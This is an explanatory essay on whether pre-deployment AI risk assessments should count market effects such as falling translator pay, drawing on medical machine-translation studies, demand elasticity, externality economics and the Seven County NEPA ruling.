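# Pre-deployment AI risk assessments and second-order market effects

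## What a pre-deployment assessment is and what a market effect is

A pre-deployment assessment evaluates a system's risks before it is released or used. For AI systems, the developer usually does the assessment, though sometimes a regulator or a large customer does, and it usually asks what people could do with the system and how it might fail. Critics think these questions miss AI's biggest effects, which they say come through prices, wages and the replacement of one kind of work by another, and so reach people who never use the system. Machine translation is a useful example because researchers have studied both its mistakes and its market.

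Machine translation mistakes can be dangerous. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional translators with a Microsoft machine-translation product on 148 passages from 34 real sheets of instructions that families take home from Seattle Children's Hospital. Both translated the passages into Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali, and other professional translators graded the results without knowing which came from the machine. One of the machine's errors was translating "feeding tube" as "test tube". In Somali, 92 per cent of the machine's passages contained an error serious enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient, compared with 13 per cent of the professionals' passages. In Spanish, the figure was 7 per cent for both.

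Results like these depend heavily on the language and the model. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, translate 100 discharge sheets. The doctors and medical interpreters who checked the translations judged them accurate.

The same technology has changed what translators earn. An agency that once paid a freelancer to translate a text from scratch can now have a machine translate it and pay for "post-editing", which means correcting the output. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, collected 370 responses from freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland and found that Belgian agencies paid on average about 10 euro cents a word for translation and 6 for post-editing. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) reports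 a Swedish union survey in which 46 per cent of translators said that AI was pushing pay down and 36 per cent said that it had made work harder to find. But Girletti and Lefer also cite a 2024 European survey in which about 70 per cent of 600 respondents said their rates had held steady or risen.

### The steps of an assessment

Assessments vary widely in length and formality, but most follow the same steps: list the hazards, test the system, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, add safeguards, and decide whether to deploy. The Seattle study was research rather than a formal release review, but it includes nearly all of these steps and is small enough to follow easily.

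A hazard is a potential source of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes it from the event it may lead to and the consequence of that event. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. At the hospital, the hazard is a translation system that can drop a line, the event is a family receiving a sheet without the sentence about rescue medication, and the consequence is the child going without the medicine. The hospital's informatics staff also feared that a large language model might invent text, which is partly why the team tested a dedicated translation product instead.

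Testing should copy the conditions of use. Martos and colleagues chose sheets that the hospital had issued because these are messier than the polished leaflets most earlier studies relied on. Graders scored each passage for severity from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect on care), and paediatricians settled the cases where a translator could not judge the clinical impact. To estimate likelihood, the team calculated the share of passages that scored 3 or lower. This share measures how often serious errors appear, but a full estimate of risk would also include how often parents act on them.

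The next step is safeguards. The obvious one here is a human check, which US federal rules already require for machine translation of medical documents when accuracy is essential. The last step is the decision, and the team had set its standard in advance. The machine's average score must not trail the professionals' by 0.2 points or more on the five-point scale. Spanish met this standard on the severity of errors and on adequacy (accuracy and completeness), but missed it on fluency and, very narrowly, on meaning. The other languages failed on every measure, and the team concluded that the system needed more development before any hospital used it for those languages.

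Developers of the most capable models follow much the same steps for different hazards, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. In the Seattle study, professional translators wrote the human versions and did most of the grading, but the researchers had no reason to ask about their fees.

### Direct effects and market effects

A direct effect is what happens to a system's users, or to the people its outputs are applied to, because of a particular use or failure. The family with the faulty Somali sheet has suffered one. In Colliander's article, the medical translator Carol Bereuter describes an AI translation that mistranslated the symbol for "micro" as "milli", making a dose a thousand times too high. A patient who took that dose would also suffer a direct effect.

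*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) applies a strict version of this idea to more than 200 recorded AI incidents, counting a harm only when it is directly linked to the system's behaviour. Some of these harms are financial. For example, Hoffmann includes online marketplaces that allegedly tuned their search rankings to favour their own brands at competitors' expense. The ranking itself caused the competitors' losses, so they are a direct effect rather than a market effect. A direct effect can therefore be financial as well as bodily.

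A second-order market effect is a change that reaches people through prices, wages, quantities or substitution after a system is adopted, whether or not they use the system themselves. It is second-order because the system first changes what something costs, and the new cost then changes what people buy, charge and earn. These effects can occur without any malfunction, and may be strongest where the system works best. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, suggest that translators between English and French may face more pressure because AI tools handle that pair relatively well. By that reasoning, the Seattle results for Spanish, which are reassuring about patients, are the ones that should worry translators, and a system's direct risks and its market effects can move in opposite directions.

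Much of the market effect is substitution, the shift from one product, worker or supplier to another when relative prices change. For example, an agency that used to buy a day of translation might now buy machine output plus an hour of correction. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026) distinguishes outright substitution, in which AI supplies a substantial part of what the customer was paying for, from "compression", in which the service survives at a lower price or margin. For the translator, correcting machine output (post-editing) looks like compression, because the job still exists but at a lower rate.

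*Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025) summarises a study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, which compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment had declined in areas with heavier use of Google Translate. Better machine translation was also associated with weaker demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes poorly paid post-editing and translators leaving the industry, but also a growing range of technology-related jobs for which linguists qualify.

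### What a lower price does to spending

How much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. Economists often assume, for convenience, that the elasticity is the same at every price. That gives

Q = Q₀ (P/P₀)^(−e)

where P₀ and Q₀ are the old price and quantity, P and Q the new ones, and e the elasticity, written as a positive number. Spending is price times quantity, so new spending divided by old spending is (P/P₀)^(1−e). If the price falls by 60 per cent, P/P₀ is 0.4, and:

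- for e below 1, the exponent is positive and spending falls (at e = 0.5, to 0.4^0.5 ≈ 0.63 of its old level);
- for e above 1, the exponent is negative and spending rises (at e = 1.5, to 0.4^(−0.5) ≈ 1.58 times its old level).

At exactly 1, people buy two and a half times as much and spend the same as before.

A cut of that size is plausible. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, says one big agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. Another translator in the article says per-word rates fell by about half. These are individual accounts of what agencies pay translators, and what clients pay agencies may not fall by the same proportion.

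The formula also gives the size of the rebound effect, the extra use caused by a price cut, which offsets part or all of the saving. After a 60 per cent price cut, a hospital that kept its volume fixed would save $60 of every $100 it had spent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would translate 58 per cent more words and save only about $37. Above an elasticity of 1, the rebound exceeds the saving and the bill rises.

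Whether rebound is bad depends on what the extra use is for. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* reports that more than 25 million patients in the United States prefer a language other than English, and hospitals rarely translate their written materials in time. Rebound in this case gives more families materials they can read, which is good if the translations are accurate.

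Total spending is a poor guide to who receives the money. Spending on translation could rise while most of the increase goes to software companies. A Belgian freelance translator whose rate has fallen from 10 cents a word to 6 has to translate two-thirds more words to earn the same amount, and may not find that much work.

The analysis so far treats translation as if it were the only market. Economists call this partial equilibrium analysis, which studies one market and holds the others fixed. General equilibrium analysis lets all connected markets adjust, so that translators who leave look for other work and hospitals spend their savings on something else. Of the 197 Quebec translators who answered Bowker and Rodrigues's question about leaving the profession, 29.4 per cent were thinking of doing so because of AI. Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that a shrinking profession could produce less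 of the good text from which future models learn, and so make the models worse. This is a conjecture, but analysis of a single market cannot capture feedback of this kind. Similar feedback could weaken safeguards, since a rule requiring human review works only while there are enough people to do it.

A pecuniary externality is a gain or loss to third parties that occurs only through market prices. For example, when agencies switch to cheap machine translation, freelance translators' rates fall. The freelancers lose income, while a clinic that still hires human translators gains because it now pays them less.

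### What would have happened anyway

Any claim about a direct or market effect is a comparison with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the release, including what rival suppliers would have sold. If Microsoft had never offered its translation product, agencies could have gone to Google, DeepL or a general AI assistant. One product's effect on translators' rates may therefore be small even if the technology's overall effect is large.

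Other factors also contributed. *A technology-oriented mapping of the language and translation industry* (2026) points to outsourcing, platform work and the industry's habit of presenting its premium services as superior to "simple translation". In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), 77 per cent of language companies attributed the fall in activity to structural change in the industry, mainly the rapid adoption of language technology, and 9 per cent to outside factors such as the economy. The survey's preamble warns that these are opinions, and they can't substitute for a counterfactual.

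Assessing direct effects requires the comparison just as much. Professional translation of a discharge sheet commonly takes several days, so the realistic alternative to a bad Somali translation may be a sheet in English, and it is not obvious which is worse for the family.

### Indirect effects that are not market effects

Chin uses the term "second-order" risks differently. In Chin's example, mass unemployment from automation is a first-order effect, and the political instability that follows is a second-order one. Under the definition above, unemployment that comes about through wages and substitution is a market effect. The political instability is not, because it reaches people through politics, though a market effect may be one of its causes. The last step in a market effect must be a price, a wage or a purchase.

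Changes in habits are not market effects, for the same reason. Hoffmann sets aside several harms that seldom occur as separate incidents, including students' overreliance on AI and the strain that AI companions put on human relationships. Both are indirect and diffuse, but neither works through a market. Energy use is also on Hoffmann's list. A data centre's emissions are a physical effect, while the higher electricity bills it causes for nearby households are a market effect.

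### Where the disagreement lies

Critics of present practice say assessors should estimate market effects before release, because those effects may outweigh the direct ones. Defenders of a narrow assessment say it should cover only direct effects, which a developer can test for and fix, and leave prices and wages to ordinary economic policy. Others agree that market effects matter but doubt that anyone can forecast them well, so they would rather track prices and employment after release and respond to the changes they find.

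Much of this depends on facts. If current assessments already cover wages and prices, the critics are asking for little that is new, and if AI's market effects have been small so far, they are asking for effort in the wrong place. Trust in a forecast should depend on how well people have predicted technologies' indirect effects in the past and how good current forecasting models are. Even a trustworthy forecast has little use if it wouldn't change any developer's or regulator's decision, which is a real possibility wherever a rival is ready to sell much the same product.

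## The case for counting market effects before release

Critics who want assessors to count market effects before release start from the observation that a technology can do damage even when it works properly and nobody abuses it. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person uses a system to do wrong, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They added a "structural" perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives and competition around it and how those in turn shape the technology.

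Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the First World War. On one well-known reading, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that armies had to mobilise at full speed or not at all, which pushed governments towards war even though the trains ran as planned. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. To recognise a structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would change if one person behaved better. Stopping a criminal removes a misuse risk, and a more careful engineer reduces an accident risk, but a structural risk stays about the same whoever behaves better.

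Falling translation rates fit this description. An agency that keeps paying full rates out of loyalty to its freelancers will lose clients to agencies that don't, and rates will fall anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name labour displacement and monopoly among the harms that could arise "even if no accidents take place and no one obviously misuses the technology". But they give these economic harms only a sentence, and their fuller examples of AI changing people's incentives come from nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. The category is also broader and looser than "market effect". A nuclear crisis can be structural without involving prices, and Chin associates the word "structural" with feedback loops and cascading failures, which a slow decline in freelance pay need not include.

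### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind include this kind of concern in the testing scheme they propose in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The scheme has three layers. The capability layer covers the system by itself, such as how often it states falsehoods. The human interaction layer covers people using it, such as whether readers believe the falsehoods. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment, for example whether the public still trusts the news. For a translation system, evaluators would examine the error rate, what parents do with a faulty discharge sheet, and how the pay and number of translators change.

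"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" includes labour markets among its examples of systemic impact. It argues that some effects emerge only when very many people use a system, and that others are too small to detect in any one user's case but become clear across a population. Its survey of existing evaluations found few that looked beyond a system's capabilities.

Evaluators can work on all the layers at once, so they need not leave economic effects until last. Weidinger and colleagues concede that a system's direct impacts may not be known until after deployment, but say that forecasts and comparable technologies can give a first idea of the risks. The case for assessing market effects before release depends on that modest claim. That case is fairly strong for translation, where economists already have years of data on how Google Translate affected employment, but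 weaker for a system that does something new and has no such predecessor.

### Recent versions of the argument

By 2025 the idea had support well beyond a few specialists. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It describes assessing and forecasting AI's societal impacts as "one of the most central goals of risk assessments", and lists labour, inequality and market concentration among the impacts that field tests should examine. It also warns that evaluations of individual systems might miss risks that emerge when AI interacts with existing economic and political structures.

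The document also states plainly that such forecasting is very hard. It recommends methods from fields such as nuclear safety, including scenario analysis and structured expert judgement, and notes that AI assessors do not yet use them widely. Because it sets priorities for technical research and excludes policy research, it supports learning to forecast market effects but does not ask developers to make these forecasts before a launch.

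*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Heidi Lund, a trade adviser at Sweden's National Board of Trade, applies similar reasoning to European law. It argues that EU rules on AI, online platforms and product safety deal mainly with illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals. Lund is concerned about effects that build up from many lawful design choices, such as how a shop ranks its products. "A single recommendation is not harmful," Lund writes, but a million recommendations that push a whole population in the same direction may be. EU law already treats scale as a reason for extra duties in some areas. For example, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users must assess the systemic risks they create.

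Lund writes about influence on behaviour, competition and personalised pricing rather than wages. Some of the examples, such as rankings that bury small sellers, are direct effects rather than market effects. Lund also acknowledges that evidence connecting these influences to measurable trade outcomes is limited. The same reasoning still applies to translators, because when every agency cuts its rates lawfully and every product works, no regulator has a breach to investigate.

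Some developers have accepted part of the case. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper presenting OpenAI's programming model Codex, includes a section on software costs and labour markets. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) goes further and recommends building tools to forecast the economic impacts of future models. OpenAI's *Economic Impacts Research Agenda* proposes using evidence on these impacts to inform deployment policy as well as public policy. Since some developers do consider market effects, the critics' better claim is that an ordinary assessment is set up in a way that leaves them out.

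### Why an assessment would miss a market effect

Six features of an ordinary assessment would have this result, and they apply even to careful and honest assessors.

Assessors usually test one model with one user, or one output at a time. These tests leave out people who never use the product, such as a translator whose work it may affect. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute criticizes this component-by-component approach more broadly, using Hurricane Katrina as an example. After the storm, the authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences, but hollowed-out public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Some proposals deliberately exclude broad economic effects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, leaves "economic transformation generally" off its list of risks.

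Assessors normally rate the severity of an incident by asking how bad it would be if a certain thing went wrong. A fall in the going rate from 10 cents a word to 9.9 isn't an incident in this sense, because no faulty output caused it and nobody would report it.

Each release also adds little to a cumulative change. If four translation systems are already on sale, a fifth may lower rates only slightly, and its developer can truthfully say so, as the other four developers could have said of theirs. Kommerskollegium sees a precedent in chemicals, where early EU laws dealt with one substance at a time and regulators later had to address people's combined exposure to many.

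Before a product goes on sale, there is no market price to observe. The Seattle hospital team could test its system on real discharge sheets because the sheets already existed, but an assessor has to forecast what agencies will pay for post-editing with a system they haven't bought. Some evidence of market effects can still be measured before release. From the model's output alone, the Codex researchers found that it imported some software packages more often than others, which could favour certain package authors if programmers came to rely on its suggestions.

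The developer also gains from the price fall. A dosage error brings lawsuits and bad publicity, so a developer has its own reasons to look for one. It has less reason to look for harm from cheaper translation, which is what it sells. Commercial pressure can lead developers to neglect even direct risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal Uber self-driving crash of 2018, in which the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. The people who lose from market effects are even further removed from the developer. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts rated users and affected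 members of the public as the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to general-purpose developers and governments. The study calls this a moral hazard, meaning that those who could prevent a harm don't suffer it.

Finally, testers are rarely economists. Software engineers, security specialists and doctors list the hazards they know. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join them, and noted that economists were already paying more attention to AI than most of their colleagues. This is probably the easiest of the six to fix, since a developer can hire economists, although they still couldn't observe prices that don't exist yet.

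### How a risk table can score zero

An invented example puts several of these features together. A developer is about to release a translation system that will handle 10 million documents a year. Its assessors multiply the likelihood of each hazard by its severity:

| Hazard | Likelihood per document | Loss per incident | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage error injures a patient | 1 in 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
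| System leaks a private document | 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Translators earn less | 0 (no incident) | none | $0 |

The total is $2.5 million. Now suppose that 50,000 freelance translators earn $40,000 a year each, and that the release lowers their rates by 1 per cent while they do the same amount of work. Each loses $400, and together they lose

50,000 × $40,000 × 0.01 = $20 million a year,

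which is eight times the total in the table. None of them used the system, and none of its translations had to be wrong.

The assessors might respond by treating the pay cut as certain, with a likelihood of 1. If their severity scale starts at a loss of $1,000 per person, the score is 1 × 0, which is still zero. Suppose further that ten developers each release such a system, and each release lowers rates by another 1 per cent. A translator's annual loss is then

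$40,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ $3,825,

or about $191 million for the whole profession. That is well above the $1,000 threshold, yet all ten assessments correctly reported that their own release cost nobody more than $400.

The zero comes from counting per incident and per person, not from the multiplication, and a table that added losses across people would avoid it. The severity scale in Saeri and colleagues adds them this way. It rates a total financial loss of $1 million to $100 million as "substantial" and one of $100 million to $10 billion as "severe", so one release in the example would be substantial and all ten together would be severe. But the same scale also rates 1 to 99 casualties as "substantial". Someone who adds up pay cuts this way therefore has to decide whether 50,000 losses of $400 are as bad as a death, which the first table didn't require.

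### Is the missing effect large, and is it a harm?

The example assumed that the release would lower rates by 1 per cent, and its result depends on that figure. If rates fell by 0.01 per cent instead, each translator would lose $4 a year and the profession $200,000, less than a tenth of what the table already counts. All six features would still be present. They are a good reason to look for a market effect, because they show that assessors would probably miss a large one, but they do not indicate how large the effect is.

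Expert opinion on the size of these effects is mixed. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, inequality and unemployment had an 11 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 even if governments and companies took sensible precautions, and only four other risks stayed above 10 per cent. Without precautions, it wasn't among the five most severe risks. The study's threshold for a catastrophic financial loss is also low for this purpose, at $100 billion, or roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. Wage changes spread over many countries could reach that without being what most people would call a catastrophe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the current harm from social and structural risks as limited, with effects that accumulate over time.

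It is also unclear whether the effect is a harm at all. In the example, the translators' clients keep the $20 million that the translators lose, and a hospital might spend its share on translating more discharge sheets. An assessor who counted only the losers would have to mark down every product that undercuts its rivals, including a cheaper insulin, because it reduces the income of whoever sells the expensive kind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say that the structural perspective should be used to look for benefits too. A fair version of the critics' proposal would therefore report both gains and losses, and who receives each. Such a report would support a warning about losses to groups such as translators much more often than a finding that the release does net harm.

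The critics' most ambitious reply is that such losses balance out only while the losers can earn a living some other way. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that about 60 per cent of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. People influence what the economy produces largely because businesses need their work and pay them for it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers could move to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work better and more cheaply, wages shrink as a share of income, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to supply what they want. This could happen without any malfunction, misuse or sudden jump in capability, because firms that keep humans in charge would lose to firms that don't.

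On this account, the loss is more than a transfer between translators and hospitals, but this assumes that AI replaces human work almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument also fits poorly with assessing each release separately. Kulveit and colleagues trace the danger to adoption by competing firms throughout the economy, so even if a developer modelled its own product perfectly and withheld it, the process would continue almost unchanged.

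## The case for a narrow assessment and the case for monitoring instead

People can accept that AI's market effects are large and still want to leave them out of a pre-deployment assessment, because they think the release decision should depend only on direct harms or because they would rather monitor market effects after release.

### What a release test can decide

A release assessment decides whether a launch can go ahead, so it needs a criterion that somebody can check beforehand. The Seattle hospital team used a 0.2-point margin, which it checked by grading the translated passages. A rule that a release must not cut translators' rates by more than 2 per cent would be much harder to apply. With no market price to observe yet, two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts by assuming different elasticities. OpenAI's safety framework tracks a risk only if it is measurable.

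A failed test should also show the developer what to fix. If a system does badly in Somali, the developer can train it on more Somali or add a human check. A developer whose product fails because it would lower wages can only make the product worse or more expensive, which removes the benefit along with the harm.

Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) argues that laws requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. This supports a narrow assessment, because whether hospitals or translators should have a particular $20 million is a policy decision that a software company's safety team has no special standing to make. But Kaminski also argues that risk regulation copes badly with harms that are hard to quantify and tends to lose sight of the people who suffer them. Choosing criteria because they are testable would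 have this result. Testability is a good reason to leave wages out of the pre-deployment assessment, but it doesn't make wages less important than dosage errors.

Defenders of a narrow assessment also say that a developer should answer for what its system does, not for how a market responds. If a machine translates "feeding tube" as "test tube", the product is at fault, but if an agency cuts its rate for post-editing, its managers chose the new rate, influenced by competitors and clients. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports a related complaint that regulating models instead of their uses can block productive applications while preventing little harm. The argument about responsibility is weaker when a developer can foresee the market's response. A company that sells a post-editing tool to translation agencies knows what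 the agencies will do with it.

### Seven County: a railway and the oil it would carry

The US Supreme Court dealt with a very similar problem in 2025. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they approve a project with significant environmental effects. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which authorises new railways, approved an 88-mile line linking Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network, mainly to carry crude oil to distant refineries. The Board's impact statement was more than 3,600 pages long. It acknowledged that the line would increase drilling and estimated the greenhouse gases from burning the oil, but did not examine in detail the environmental effects of the extra drilling and refining.

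The extra drilling is a market response by oil producers, and the Board would drill no wells itself. A railway makes it cheaper to get oil to buyers, so producers keep more of the price of each barrel and drill more. The resulting pollution is physical, but like translators' incomes, it depends on how other firms respond when a cost changes.

Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court threw out the approval and parts of the impact statement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), the judges reasoned that the Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harms outweighed its benefits, so it had to consider those harms even if it could not control drilling.

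On 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch taking no part. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on how far an impact statement should reach. The majority also held that NEPA did not require the Board to study drilling and refining, even though more drilling was foreseeable, because these were projects separate in time or place from the railway. Kavanaugh wrote that a modest project should not become "a scapegoat for everything that ensues". The Board had no power over oil development, and it couldn't turn the oil away because railways must carry any lawful freight customers bring.

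Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result with a shorter argument. In the extract published in *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), she reasons that the Board could not lawfully reject the railway over harms that third parties would cause, and that an agency need not study effects it cannot lawfully act on.

Several legal scholars think the majority's account of causation is wrong. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) points out that the law of negligence often holds people responsible for what others foreseeably do next. For example, a landlord who refuses to mend a tenant's lock may be liable for a burglary. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) adds that judges accept much longer chains of causation when they decide who may bring a lawsuit. If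 the Board had cancelled the railway, the owners of the oil rights could probably have sued, because their loss would have been traceable to the cancellation. An agency can also divide one big project into small ones so that none needs a full review, an old problem known as segmentation. The majority allowed for this by saying that closely connected projects may be a single project. The ten translation systems that each lower rates by 1 per cent present a similar problem.

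The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) argues that agencies with broader powers, such as those that lease public land for drilling, may still have to count downstream emissions. The majority allowed agencies to leave such effects out but did not advise them to. NEPA binds federal agencies, so the case is only an analogy for AI developers.

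The two opinions in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* support different conclusions when applied by analogy to AI developers. Under the majority's reasoning, a translation agency that cuts its rates is a separate business making a later decision, so the developer may leave the rate cut out of its assessment. Under Sotomayor's reasoning, whether the developer may leave it out depends on whether the developer could act on the finding. The Board could not refuse a railway because of harms from the oil industry, but a developer can hold back a product or charge more for it for any reason. The concurrence therefore gives a much stronger defense to a regulator whose statute covers only safety than to a company deciding about its own release.

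### Why price changes can be mere transfers

The economic argument for a narrow assessment goes further, because it implies that most market effects do not harm society. Economists distinguish pecuniary externalities, which affect people through prices, from technological externalities, which affect them directly, as when smoke dirties a neighbour's washing. In the standard theory, only technological externalities make an economy inefficient. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain this reasoning clearly before arguing against it.

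Suppose a price rises by a small amount dp. Buyers of x units pay x·dp more and sellers of y units receive y·dp more. In a market where supply equals demand, x equals y, so the gains and losses cancel:

y·dp − x·dp = 0

When a price falls, sellers lose what buyers gain, so the sum is still zero. If the 50,000 translators in the invented example charged 10 cents a word, they would be translating 20 billion words a year, so a fall of a tenth of a cent per word would move $20 million a year from them to their clients.

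When the price of translation falls, clients also order a little more of it, and a few translators take other work. For a small price change, these adjustments have almost no effect on anyone's welfare, because at the old rate the last word a client ordered was barely worth its price and the translator closest to quitting was nearly indifferent between staying and leaving. Economists call this an envelope argument.

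Greenwald and Stiglitz state the result for small changes, but in the standard theory a large price fall caused by a cheaper rival produces a net gain. Suppose the rate drops from 10 cents to 6 and the corrected machine output is as good as the old translations. If translators keep handling 20 billion words, they lose 4 cents on each, or $800 million. Clients save that $800 million and also buy extra words that weren't worth 10 cents to them. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, their total gain is about $900 million. Translators who leave for better-paid work lose less than those who stay, so the net gain is at least $100 million. An agency might keep part of the saving as profit, but that would only change who gains.

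This result needs strong assumptions, however. Markets must be competitive, people must know what they are buying, and markets must be complete, meaning people can trade everything that matters to them, including insurance against any future misfortune.

### When price changes matter more

Translators cannot buy insurance against a fall in their rates. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) examine this kind of gap in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, noting that "we do not insure people on their earning abilities". They model two groups who produce different goods and trade them. Each of two equally likely futures is good for one group and bad for the other, and nobody can buy insurance. People therefore protect themselves by shifting some effort towards their own bad future. But when a group produces more in its good future, its product becomes cheaper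 for the other group, which is then having its bad one. People ignore this benefit to others, so they take too little risk. In the model, if everyone took a little more risk, each person's expected welfare would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106.

The improvement is only about an eighth of one per cent, though Lee and Zeckhauser chose the numbers for illustration. A bigger problem for an assessor is that a second example with different numbers gives the opposite result, with everyone better off being more cautious. When insurance is missing, price effects can make an economy inefficient, but an assessor cannot infer the direction from the missing insurance alone.

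Greenwald and Stiglitz showed more generally that when markets are incomplete or information is imperfect, which they say is true of practically every economy, a government can almost always find some tax or subsidy that makes everyone better off. This is because prices then affect other things people care about, such as the average quality of goods on sale or how long it takes to find a job. In one of their examples, buyers know only the average quality of what a market offers, and any small tax that raises the average is beneficial. Translation could work this way. If low post-editing rates drove out the best translators and clients couldn't judge quality before paying, all clients would get worse work on average, including those who had never used machine translation.

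Costly job changes undermine the argument more directly. Suppose the price again falls from 10 cents a word to 6, but machines take over half of the 20 billion words and the translators who did them find no other work. Those translators lose the full 10 cents a word, or $1 billion, and the rest lose 4 cents a word, or $400 million. Clients still gain about $900 million, so society is roughly $500 million worse off if the idle translators get no value from their free time. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a recent model by Beraja and Zorzi in which firms automate too much when displaced workers cannot borrow to get through the move to new jobs, because firms ignore that hardship.

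Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that automation can hurt the firms that do it. In their model, N identical firms sell to customers who include the sector's own workers. Replacing a worker saves a firm s, but the worker then spends less, which cuts the sector's revenue by ℓ. The firm bears only ℓ/N of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, whereas firms deciding together would choose (s − ℓ)/k, where k measures how quickly further automation becomes harder. In their illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of lost pay. This makes s 0.7 of the wage and ℓ 0.35, so a sector with very many firms automates twice as much as those firms would jointly prefer, and owners lose as well as workers.

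But part of that loss is a price change. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so when spending falls, the price falls too, and outside customers pay less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this gain because they add up incomes in money. They also assume at first that owners spend nothing in the sector, and they find that dropping this assumption narrows the gap.

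Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, simulates households that cannot insure against their skills losing value, and finds that much depends on what happens to displaced workers. In one scenario, automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up, wears out existing equipment and enriches a few owners, and both consumption and capital fall. With higher productivity and wider ownership, both rise. Consumption also rises if the only change is that AI helps people move up. A rough comparison with US data puts the present economy near the boundary between the good and bad scenarios.

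Some people would object to the translators' loss even if the transfer were perfectly efficient. Greenwald and Stiglitz note that their formulas assume a government that can compensate losers with direct payments, and that otherwise gains and losses must be weighted according to who receives or bears them. Economics cannot supply those weights, but if a government counted a translator's dollar as worth one and a half of a client's, the $20 million transfer would count as a net loss of $10 million.

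So the claim that price changes are mostly transfers is a fair starting point, but it is incomplete. That does not make holding back a release the right remedy, and none of these economists proposes it. They mainly propose taxes and subsidies, which apply to every firm in a market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that data on a whole sector would be enough to set the tax they favour. Such data would come from monitoring the sector after firms start using AI.

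### Watching the market instead of forecasting it

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, and favored choices that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be mistakes.

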